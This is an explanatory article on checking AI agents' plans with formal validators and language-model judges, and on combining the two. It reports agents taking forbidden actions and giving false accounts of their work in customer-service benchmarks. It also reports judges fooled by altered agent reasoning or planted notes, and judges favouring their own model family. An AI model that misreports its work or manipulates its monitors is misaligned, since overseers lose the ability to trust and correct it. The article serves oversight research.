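The judge's written simulation is also less rigorous than a validator's. In one trace, the judge's list of facts describes the same block as both clear and not clear. The verdict was still right, but the mistake could have mattered if a later step had used that block.

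### Why a verdict without written steps is hard

There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble when a model gives its verdict straight after reading a plan. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can learn from short plans how to verify longer ones. It depends on the domain. In what they call a well-formed domain, every effect of an action changes something, so an action never makes a fact true when it already was. The network can then work out whether a fact holds by counting the actions that made it true and those that made it false, which transformers can learn to do for plans of any length.

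The database migration described earlier isn't well-formed, because the agent can back up twice in a row. If it then cleans up, no backup is left, even though two actions created a backup and only one deleted it. The network therefore can't just count these actions and has to find the last one that affected the backup. Sarrof and colleagues proved that in some STRIPS domains, this requirement puts plan verification outside the class of tasks that transformers can be expected to learn for plans of any length.

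Their experiments with small networks supported this. After training on plans of up to 100 steps, the networks accurately judged plans of up to 200 steps in well-formed domains. Accuracy fell as plans got longer in a domain where an action might have no effect, and it was no better than chance in a puzzle where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, depending on their current state. Rewriting the puzzle with a separate action for each combination of lights made it well-formed, and the network then judged its plans perfectly.

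These results concern networks that answer immediately. A judge that writes out the state after each action only has to update the latest state, so it doesn't need to count or search back through the plan. This may be part of why the DeepMind prompt works.

Errors can still build up when a model writes out the steps. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's results on multiple-choice questions from *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of planning skills. GPT-4o scored 80% to 100% on predicting the results of actions in six domains, but 30% to 100% on validating whole plans. (All the scores are multiples of ten, which suggests very few questions per domain.) If a judge checks each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will check a 20-step plan without error 82% of the time, but a 200-step plan only 13% of the time.

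### Does better planning mean better judging?

Newer models can handle far longer plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from a recent planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models received the PDDL files and had to write a plan without tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best classical planner, given 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and the older GPT-3.5 solved none.

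Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, though GPT-5 dropped to 152. In four of the eight domains, Gemini often identified the underlying puzzle in its written reasoning, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, where it never did so, it lost only seven of the 141 problems it had solved with the normal names. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that language models only retrieve familiar plans.

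Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. A model can hardly write a plan that long without tracking the state, and tracking the state is also most of what a judge has to do. The finding that GPT-4 lost track of preconditions in short Blocksworld plans is therefore a poor guide to how well current models judge plans.

However, a planner can choose a route that is easy to follow. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from scratch. A judge has to follow whatever plan it receives, including one with a subtle mistake in the middle. The experiment also didn't measure how often Gemini would notice such a mistake, because VAL checked every plan. Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and we don't know whether it would have judged those failed attempts valid.

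How much a verdict can be trusted also depends on how often the agent's plans are valid. Suppose 90% of them are valid and the judge has the error rates that GPT-4 had on Blocksworld. Out of 1,000 plans, the judge would accept 19 of the 100 faulty ones and reject 139 of the 900 good ones. Only about 2% of the accepted plans would be faulty, but 63% of the rejected plans would be good, and people might start to ignore the rejections. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as planning improves, but a better planner's mistakes may be harder to spot.

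A more direct measurement from July 2026 covers only small open models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters on a harder version of *ACPBench*. This version has eight kinds of question, including one that asks for the first invalid step in a plan. The pattern of right and wrong answers pointed to two separate abilities. Plan validation depends mainly on the ability to work out what individual actions require and change, which improved with model size and with written reasoning.

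The models were still bad at judging answers. When Huang and colleagues asked them whether candidate answers to the benchmark's questions were valid, the models were right only half the time on average. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models contained some information about validity that their verdicts didn't reflect.

Unlike a formal validator, a language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same plan. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare GPT-5.4's plans with reference answers, and repeated the judging three times on the same plans. The measured success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 points on one of them.

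None of these experiments provides false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for a 2026 frontier model. There is good reason to think such a model would judge plans better than GPT-4 did in 2023, especially if the prompt makes it write out each state, but these error rates can't be worked out from planning scores.

### Judging single actions and impossible tasks

An agent usually works from a description in ordinary language. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this with 50 tasks, including moving hospital patients between wards and assigning traffic to servers. The agents read each task in English, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was possible. An impossible action ended the attempt because it might be unsafe in a real system.

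One version of the agent had a critic, a separate call to the same model that could reject each proposed action and give a reason. The critic made almost no difference to safety. On solvable tasks, 66% of attempts ended in an impossible action with the critic and 67% without it. The share of attempts that ran out of their allowed calls rose from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejected proposal used up a call. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the current state, so it had no independent way to catch the agent's mistakes about it. The agents could look up the state, but did so before only 7% of their actions.

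Ten of the tasks were impossible, such as a delivery task in which the destination city had lost its only truck. The right response was to report that no plan existed. Across all versions of the agents and of systems that planned everything in advance, the models did this in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks. They made one false report in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. A report that a goal was out of reach was therefore nearly always right, but the absence of a report was only weak evidence that the task could be solved. The version with the critic didn't recognise any of the impossible tasks.

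Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. But Huang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this weakness to last longer than the others. The second ability they identified, reasoning about what can ever be reached from a given state, barely improved in their models with size or written reasoning. Stechly and colleagues expected computational difficulty to be largely irrelevant to language models, but the models struggle with this problem, which is also harder for a program than checking a plan.

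## What can a language-model judge catch in an open-ended plan?

Suppose a manager asks an office agent to organise a farewell lunch for a colleague named Dana. Nobody can list everything the agent might do, because it can write emails, search the web and fill in forms on any restaurant's site. The goal is stated in ordinary English, and most of the standards for a good farewell lunch are unwritten. For example, the restaurant should serve something Dana can eat, and the invitation shouldn't mention why Dana is leaving. A plan like this is open-ended, and a validator can't check it until someone has written a domain model that covers these actions and standards.

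These are some of the faults that a language model might notice in open-ended plans:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant step | To find the cheapest red T-shirt on a website, the agent plans to log in, which the task doesn't require. |
| Invented fact | The same plan selects "Nike Red T-Shirt 330" before any search has shown that this product exists. |
| Missing step | A plan for making a sandwich slices the bread but never puts the sandwich together. |
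| Misread request | The manager wants a lunch at a restaurant, and the agent plans to order takeaway. |
| Breach of an unwritten norm | The invitation tells the whole company that Dana is leaving because of illness. |
| Foreseeable hazard | A robot puts a knife down where a child can reach it. |

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave their planner the T-shirt plan as an example of what to avoid. They also compared a model's plans for 104 web tasks with plans based on experts' annotations. About 29% of the steps in the model's English plans matched nothing in the experts' plans, while only 4% of the experts' steps were missing from the model's. But an extra step isn't always a fault. One was a second search in case the first found nothing, which a careful person might include.

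Some faults appear only when the agent acts. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send several people messages about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, didn't notice that the switch had failed, and sent Mark's password to Mike. The plan was fine, so to catch this mistake a judge would have to compare the next action with what is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues use judges this way, with a separate prompt for each type of risk, so nobody has to list every action an agent could take.

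### Household plans, line by line

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 100 recordings, containing 1,408 actions, from TEACh, a dataset of household chores that people carried out in a simulator. The "plans" were therefore records of what people did, including their detours and mistakes, rather than plans written by a language model.

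The judge receives the goal and the list of actions. It explains what each action does and whether the goal requires it, marks unnecessary actions for removal, and notes any missing ones. A second model, the planner, then edits the list. This repeats until the judge has no more objections, up to five rounds.

In the results below, recall is the share of faults that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that pointed to real faults. The ranges cover four planners.

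| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall in the loop | Precision in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Simple hand-written rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

DeepSeek-R1 almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed about a third of the faults, and the loop didn't help. GPT o4-mini reached the highest recall, 90%, but its precision fell to 80% with the same planner. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance of precision and recall.

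The loop settled 62% of the sequences after one round, 89% after two and 96.5% after three. A sequence counts as settled once the judge stops flagging problems, so a plan with a fault the judge can't detect settles just as fast as a good one.

The judges were good at catching local absurdities, such as turning off a microwave that was never on or picking up a remote control while cooking. They tended to miss waste that spanned many steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also flagged some good steps. When someone setting a table fetched a second plate, the judge treated this as pointless repetition, partly because the list labeled both plates "Plate" and the judge had no view of the room.

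Most of these faults only waste time. The experiment shows that judges can tidy up a plan much better than a few simple rules can, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a dangerous step.

### Judging without an answer key

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, study a situation closer to vetting an agent. Their benchmark has 4,209 planning tasks in 22 areas, including travel, budgeting and software, and uses a language model to score the plans. To test the scoring, they had people label 720 plans as correct or incorrect and compared several judges' verdicts with those labels.

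In the main test, the judge also received a reference answer, one plan known to work, with instructions to accept other valid plans. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human labels most often, 92.22% of the time. Without the reference answer, its agreement fell to 80.83%.

The published percentages imply that 413 of the plans were good and 307 were faulty, which makes it possible to work out the two kinds of error:

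| Judge | Reference answer | Agreement with people | Faulty plans accepted | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 92.2% | 44 of 307 (14%) | 12 of 413 (3%) |
| GPT-5 | yes | 88.6% | 28 of 307 (9%) | 54 of 413 (13%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 78.6% | 114 of 307 (37%) | 40 of 413 (10%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 80.8% | 96 of 307 (31%) | 42 of 413 (10%) |

The last row matters most for vetting new plans, because nobody has a reference answer for a new task. Without one, Gemini 3 Pro accepted more than twice as many faulty plans as it did with one, and about one in five of the plans it accepted was faulty (96 of 467).

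The table also shows that GPT-5 agreed with people less often than Gemini 3 Pro did but let fewer faulty plans through. GPT-5 may therefore be the better judge for an agent that can delete files or spend money. Sun and colleagues didn't report how GPT-5 performs without the reference answer, and all of these models date from 2025.

### Rules broken on the way to a correct result

After a task ends, judges can look for faults that an outcome test misses, such as the unconfirmed returns that τ-bench scores as successes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) set out to measure how common such faults are in that benchmark.

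As the judge, GPT-5 received the shop or airline policy, the expected outcome and the whole conversation. It checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described the policy correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Of the conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes, between 27% (for GPT-5 as the agent) and 78% (for Mistral Large 3) on the airline tasks failed at least one check. Some failures were forbidden actions, and others were false statements, such as wrong refund totals and invented flight details.

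People then checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They also checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. False alarms were therefore fairly rare, but people checked only cases where the judge had found something wrong. We don't know how many violations it missed, so the true share of tainted successes could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations along with the others, and the checks can't rule out that it judged these more leniently.

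The judge in *PROBE* (2026) flagged too many violations. On 207 policy questions where two human annotators agreed, it reported a violation in 77% of cases, while the annotators found one in 20%. It missed only 4 of the 42 real violations but wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 cases without one. By contrast, the judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of deployed agents that handle transactions, caught only about a fifth of the faults. Anyone who relies on a judge therefore needs human labels for a sample of the cases it passed as well as the ones it flagged, to know which way it errs.

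Cao and colleagues concede that their method doesn't cover norms that experts follow but can't write down, so in that sense it tests an easier skill than checking the plan for Dana's lunch.

### One requirement at a time

A language-model judge may be more reliable when asked whether a plan meets specific requirements, one at a time, than when asked whether the plan is good. A list of such requirements is called a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges check individual requirements, using 2,458 cases. Each case pairs one requirement with either a research report or the record of a coding agent's work, and people labelled whether the requirement was met.

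Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that were met and on those that weren't. A judge that marks every requirement as met scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%. On the coding records, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 89.4%. Human annotators working alone averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records against the final labels, so the best models roughly matched them. However, Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that were ambiguous or couldn't be verified, and unwritten standards are often both ambiguous and impossible to verify.

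One common mistake the judge made was to accept partial evidence. In an example based on a real case, an agent was instructed never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but explained that a rule forbade it, and named the rule. Asked whether the agent had kept its instructions hidden, the judge said yes, because the key had stayed secret. The other common mistake was to add demands that weren't in the rubric, such as particular wording.

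Checking several requirements in one call saves money, but on the coding records every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often by ten points or more. Taking the majority of several verdicts helped, and most of the benefit came from the first three to five verdicts.

Checklists also play a large part in a judge for web agents from Microsoft. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report that two older judges wrongly passed at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, and that theirs wrongly passes 1% to 8%. It works roughly like this:

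1. A model writes the checklist from the task alone, before seeing what the agent did. When it wrote the checklist and scored the run in one go, it tended to invent criteria that suited the agent's behaviour.
2. For each item, the system picks out the most relevant screenshots. If they conflict with the agent's account, the screenshots win.
3. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as a warranty that the user didn't ask for, because no checklist can list every way a task might go wrong.

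The new judge also runs on a newer model than the older judges did, but Rosset and colleagues credit its design for its closer agreement with people. They estimate that better checklists alone account for about half of the improvement.

Someone vetting a plan in advance can copy the first and third steps, but not the second, because it needs screenshots that don't exist yet. Even after the task, a judge may be a worse choice than a program that can read the result directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 computer tasks, while hand-written checking programs matched it on 113.

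### Hazards that nobody mentions

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a judge will use common sense to spot dangers that no rule covers. It tested 23 models as planners on 12,279 robot tasks. The models received a description of the situation but had to work out for themselves what might be dangerous. A program then checked each plan against danger conditions that were hidden from the models. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for 28.3%.

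A judge has to make the same inference as the planner from the same description. Its advantage is that it can be prompted to look for danger, while the planner is prompted to reach a goal.

*WAtcher* (2026) tested whether judges can tell if a robot's proposed movement will cause harm. For each of 300 questions, they were given camera views, the robot's state and about one second of proposed movement. Ten general-purpose models reached at most 73.0% balanced accuracy. Richer inputs and one example of each type of hazard raised the best score to 81.0%. A detector trained for the task averaged 94.2%.

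The general models did well when the hazard was explicit in the commands, but they mostly missed collisions between the robot's two arms when the commands were only lists of joint positions. When there was a knife in the scene, they reacted to the knife and not to the position of the person's hand. A judge like this might object to every plan that involves chopping vegetables but fail to single out a plan that would cut someone.

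A written plan is very different from one second of joint movement, and language models may be better at spotting the danger in a step such as "leave the knife on the low table". Neither of these experiments measures how often they spot such dangers.

### What throws a judge off, and what helps

When Peng and colleagues told judges to be strict, the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose by 11.8 points on the coding records, while that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 fell by 9.2. A prompt that helps one judge may therefore harm another. It is best to test the exact combination of prompt and model on labelled plans from the setting where it will be used, and to repeat the test when the model changes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little evidence. A person can then review those plans.

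**Self-preference.** In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges rated how agents handled customer complaints, and each favoured agents from its own model family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5. Sun and colleagues found no sign of it in Gemini 3 Pro, which overrated its own plans by 3.3 percentage points compared with people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans by 6.7. With about 60 plans per model, the gap between those figures is about two plans. Gemini 3 Pro also had reference answers, which leave less room for favouritism.

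Choosing a judge from a different model family may not completely remove favouritism, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models outside their family that behave like them.

Judges also give too much weight to what others tell them. According to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions can make judges much more likely to call a failed task a success. Letting the judge gather its own evidence doesn't fully solve this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the system confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but still marked the migration as failed because a false note from a supposed expert said something was wrong. It gave the run a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

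One response is to show the judge only the request and the steps, without the agent's explanations. But an explanation can reveal that the agent misread the request when the steps alone don't. A compromise is to ask for one verdict with the explanations and one without, and to have a person look at any plan where the two differ. Rosset and colleagues similarly score each run with and without screenshots, and use the discrepancies to find claims that the agent made up.

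According to *BabelJudge* (2026), judges can overlook calls to tools that don't exist and wrong values passed to real ones. A short program can catch the nonexistent tools without a judge by comparing every tool name with the list of available tools.

**Errors shared with the planner.** If a planner doesn't know that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, a judge built on the same model probably won't know either. Using a different model for the judge should help. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records, though that is still more than independent judges would produce. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, chance would give roughly 4% and 7% at the judges' error rates, so some cases seem to be hard for all three.

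Sun and colleagues' experiments with revising plans support the same conclusion. When six open models had to choose their next steps, criticising their own choices using a list of fault types made five of them perform worse and left the sixth unchanged. Criticism from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same list, improved all six. But Claude was also a stronger model, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from its strength or from having a different model do the criticising.

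The list of fault types made a large difference for complete plans. InternVL3.5-241B, for example, went from 22% correct to 29% when it criticised its own plans without the list, and to 51% when it used the list. Part of this gain may come from tailoring the revisions to the judge, which scored the revised plans using the same fault types.

A judge also can't catch a mistake if recognizing it requires a fact that neither the judge nor the agent has. If nobody has told the agent or the judges that Dana is a vegetarian, judges from three different companies may all approve a plan to take Dana to a steakhouse.

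## How can a validator and a judge be combined, and when does it help?

A validator and a language-model judge tend to miss different faults, so using both can catch more than either would alone. For example, a validator can establish that a migration plan includes a backup, but it won't detect that the plan takes a shop's website down on the busiest day of the year unless someone has put the sales calendar in the domain model. A judge might flag the date but overlook a missing backup. Someone also has to decide what happens when the two disagree.

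### Ways to combine two verdicts

A strict policy is to carry out a plan only if both the validator and the judge accept it. This reduces false acceptances, because a faulty plan has to pass two checks, but it increases false rejections, because either check can block a good plan. A lenient policy, which requires only one acceptance, has the opposite effects. It is hard to justify when the validator is sound, because a plan the validator has shown to fail would still be carried out if the judge accepted it.

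Another option is to run the validator first and show the judge only the plans that pass. If this doesn't change the judge's verdicts, it accepts the same plans as requiring both to accept, with fewer calls to the judge. The validator can also give the judge evidence. *PerceptTwin* (2026) does this for robots by simulating the plan in a reconstruction of the scene. The simulator reports any step whose preconditions fail. A judge then compares the scene before and after the simulated plan to decide whether the plan does what the person asked and fits human preferences. For example, if the task was to "prep the veggies", the final state shows whether one of the two vegetables is still whole.

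Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, uses a narrower version of this order for single actions, such as shell commands and file deletions. Hand-written rules first label each action "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". The judge checks only actions labeled "warn" or "review", and the system keeps the more severe of the two verdicts, so the judge can make a verdict stricter but not more lenient. It also cannot catch a dangerous action that the rules allow.

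Limiting the judge to clauses that nobody can formalise should reduce false rejections, because the judge can no longer raise mistaken objections about matters the validator has settled. It also saves time. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change to the data, and found that the system made airline customer-service simulations take 74% longer on average. Their own rule-checking program takes microseconds. But it checks only tool calls, so a rule about what the agent may say to a customer still needs another check, such as a judge.

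How much the validator leaves for the judge to check depends on the agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that programs could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with simple checks. These benchmarks cover agents with narrow jobs and explicit rules, though. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks the paper reviewed, 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify.

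Someone also has to decide which clauses go to the validator and which go to the judge. For example, if a rule requires a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a program checks that part too, it may pass every disclosure that mentions any conflict. People can sort the clauses of a short policy by hand, but an agent in a regulated industry may face thousands of external rules.

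Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models could sort conditions into those a fixed procedure can check and those that need judgement. Four models labelled 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases and much less on regulatory text. On the rules of a deployed agent, all four leaned towards "checkable", giving that label to between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. A newer reasoning model did so for 92%. These percentages are approximate because a language model also supplied the reference labels for these rules. Wrongly labelling a condition as checkable is more dangerous than the reverse, because the condition then goes to a program and never reaches the judge or a person.

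Rhodes therefore uses agreement among the models only to propose a condition. The condition then needs a program to check it, and that program must pass three tests: it reads only data that the agent can't alter, its verdict responds when that data changes, and rewording the record doesn't affect the verdict.

A judge can also use programs as tools. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a language model write small Python checks, then selected a set that best matched labelled examples. Giving a model these checks raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points on tasks such as mathematics and coding. This arrangement is looser than a veto because the model can misread or ignore a check's result.

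Finally, a person can settle disagreements. Yang's system refers doubtful actions to a person by returning a "review" verdict. It returns the same verdict if the judge is unreachable, so the action isn't allowed by default. Similarly, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that acts if only one candidate action remains and asks a person if there are several.

### What happens to 1,000 plans

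Suppose an agent produces 1,000 plans, of which 200 are faulty. In 120 of the faulty plans, the fault is visible in the domain model, like the missing backup. In the other 80, the fault lies outside the model, like the badly chosen date. The validator catches all 120 visible faults and rejects no good plans. The judge misses 25% of each kind of fault and rejects 6% of the good plans. These figures are invented, but the judge's error rates are similar to some measured in the experiments described earlier.

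| Arrangement | Faulty plans passed | Good plans rejected | Faulty share of passed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator alone | 80 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Judge alone | 50 | 48 | 6.2% |
| Both must accept | 20 | 48 | 2.6% |
| Either may accept | 110 | 0 | 12.1% |

If both the validator and the judge must accept a plan, only 20 faulty plans get through. These are the 25% that the judge misses among the 80 plans with faults the validator can't detect. If acceptance by either one is enough, all 80 get through, along with the 30 plans whose faults the validator detects but the judge misses.

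Adding this validator to the judge stops 30 more faulty plans without blocking any more good ones. Adding the judge to the validator stops 60 more faulty plans but blocks 48 more good ones. Adding the judge is therefore worthwhile if passing a faulty plan does more than 0.8 times as much harm as refusing a good one. This is surely true when the plan could delete a database, but may not be when it books a meeting room.

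The other arrangements change these numbers a little. If the validator runs first, the judge reads 880 plans instead of 1,000. If half of the judge's 48 false rejections are mistaken objections about what the domain model covers, limiting the judge to what the domain model doesn't cover cuts false rejections to 24.

The two checks disagree about 138 plans. In 30 of these, the validator found a fault that the judge missed, and these need no review. The validator passes the other 108 but the judge rejects them; 60 are faulty and 48 are good. A reviewer who judged all 108 correctly would approve all 48 good plans. But the 20 faulty plans that both checks accept would still go through, because the reviewer would never see them.

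### Faults that both checks miss

Now suppose the judge misses half of the 80 faults outside the model, and everything else stays the same. The judge alone passes 70 faulty plans instead of 50, and the number passed when both must accept doubles from 20 to 40. The validator alone still passes 80 faulty plans, and the lenient policy still passes 110. No arrangement rejects more good plans than before.

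Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how many faulty plans both checkers miss. The validator misses 40% of all the faults and the judge now misses 35%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 14%, or 28 plans. The actual number is 40 because the judge does worst on the faults that the validator can't detect.

The judge's miss rate on faults outside the model therefore matters more than its overall score, which can be misleading. A judge that caught every fault the validator can find, and no others, would miss 40% of the faulty plans and add nothing to the validator except false rejections. If it instead caught all the faults outside the model and no others, it would miss 60% and look worse in a test, but no faulty plan would get past both it and the validator. A test on Blocksworld, where a validator can find every fault, gives little evidence of how useful a judge would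 be alongside that validator.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous vote by ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family or prompt style didn't eliminate the judges' shared errors. Neither experiment involved plans, but both suggest that ten approvals shouldn't make someone ten times as confident as one approval would.

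A validator can add more than a second judge because it fails for different reasons than a judge does. This advantage shrinks if the same language model writes the domain model and judges the plans, since it may miss the same effect in both tasks. The planner's arguments can also sway the judge, as described earlier, so the system in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) makes the planner explain how its plan avoids each harm but withholds the explanation from the judge.

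### LLM-Modulo: a generator and a bank of critics

So far, a rejected plan has simply been lost. A system can instead use the rejection to get a better plan, as in the self-checking experiments described earlier. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turned this into a general design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and other components, called critics, test them. It works as follows:

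1. The language model receives the problem and guesses a plan.
2. Where a critic needs a particular format, such as PDDL or a timeline, a language model converts the plan.
3. Hard critics test correctness, including preconditions, timing and resources. For PDDL problems, the hard critic can be the validator VAL. Soft critics assess matters such as style and the user's preferences.
4. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

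The feedback can be as brief as "No, try again", or it can name one fault or list them all. Some critics can also suggest a repair. The controller may pass on the criticisms one at a time, summarise them, or push the model towards a different sort of plan so that it doesn't keep repeating the same idea.

An expert works with a language model to draw up the domain model and signs it off once per domain. The user helps to fill in whatever the request left out once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop itself, because checking every attempt would take too much of people's time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer without realising it. The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

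They also rule out using the language model as a hard critic. They argue that it can't be reasoning its way to the answer, because it spends roughly constant time on each word it produces, while some yes-or-no questions in logic can take arbitrarily long to settle. If models instead mostly retrieve something similar to their training data, their criticism will be reliable only when that data contained plenty of corrections as well as correct answers. They also cite the experiments in which GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. And they argue that reports of successful self-checking either concern tasks such as essay writing, where nobody can measure correctness, or depend on a simulator or operating system to do the checking.

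Every plan the system returns has passed the hard critics, so it is guaranteed to be correct relative to their models. The system isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because the language model must eventually generate one that passes. With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of a set of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, where the model seldom generated a plan that was close to correct.

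On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo produced acceptable itineraries for 0.7% of requests. Adding critics that check rules such as the budget raised the success rate about sixfold within ten rounds, though it stayed under 5%. The design is meant for this kind of problem. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner can be far more efficient on problems it can handle, but their loop can also take on problems that no planner can handle, as long as critics can test parts of the answer.

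Soft critics can be language models, so the design combines a validator with a judge. However, a plan counts as a solution once all the hard critics accept it, whether or not the soft critics approve. In the 1,000-plan example, a judge in this advisory role might improve the plans, but it wouldn't block any of the 80 with faults outside the domain model.

Giving the judge a veto would block some of them, but the veto is less effective if the planner can try again after each rejection. Suppose a planner keeps proposing plans with the same unmodelled fault, and the judge misses it 25% of the time, independently in each round. The chance that at least one gets through within ten rounds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Repeated attempts don't make a sound validator less reliable in this way. A real judge's errors would be less independent, but anyone running such a loop should measure how many faulty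 plans it finally releases, as well as how many the judge misses in one reading.

### The same loop with a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran an early version, o1-preview, in the same kind of loop for at most ten rounds. The costs per solved problem below are calculated from their totals.

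| Problems | Solved directly | Solved with a checker | Cost per solved problem, directly | Cost per solved problem, with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | $2.00 | $1.29 |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $3.79 | $3.69 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 13% | 44% | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 16% | $16.41 | $17.27 |

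The loop called the model far more often, but it solved so many more problems that the cost per solution rose only moderately or even fell. The smaller o1-mini gained much less on the hard Blocksworld problems, going from 1% to 10%, so a checker can't make up for a generator that rarely comes close to a correct plan. For an easy task, a cheap model with a checker may be enough. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o mini with a checker solved 97% of the problems for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

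The experiment doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of making several attempts, and Stechly and colleagues' earlier results suggest that attempts alone account for much of the gain. A loop also has no good way to handle an impossible task. Given 100 Blocksworld problems with unreachable goals, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54. A validator would reject all 54 plans, but rejections alone don't show whether another attempt could succeed.

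### Does the argument hold now that models plan well?

Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that language models can't plan no longer holds. In the recent tests described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition problems than the best conventional planner. The computational argument is also weaker now, because reasoning models can take more time on harder questions. Valmeekam and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, had already described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

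External tools also no longer improve every model's results. La Malfa and colleagues tested models on four sets of problems, both alone and with a system that writes PDDL and uses it to plan. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. GPT-5.4 did much better with the system, solving every problem in three of the sets.

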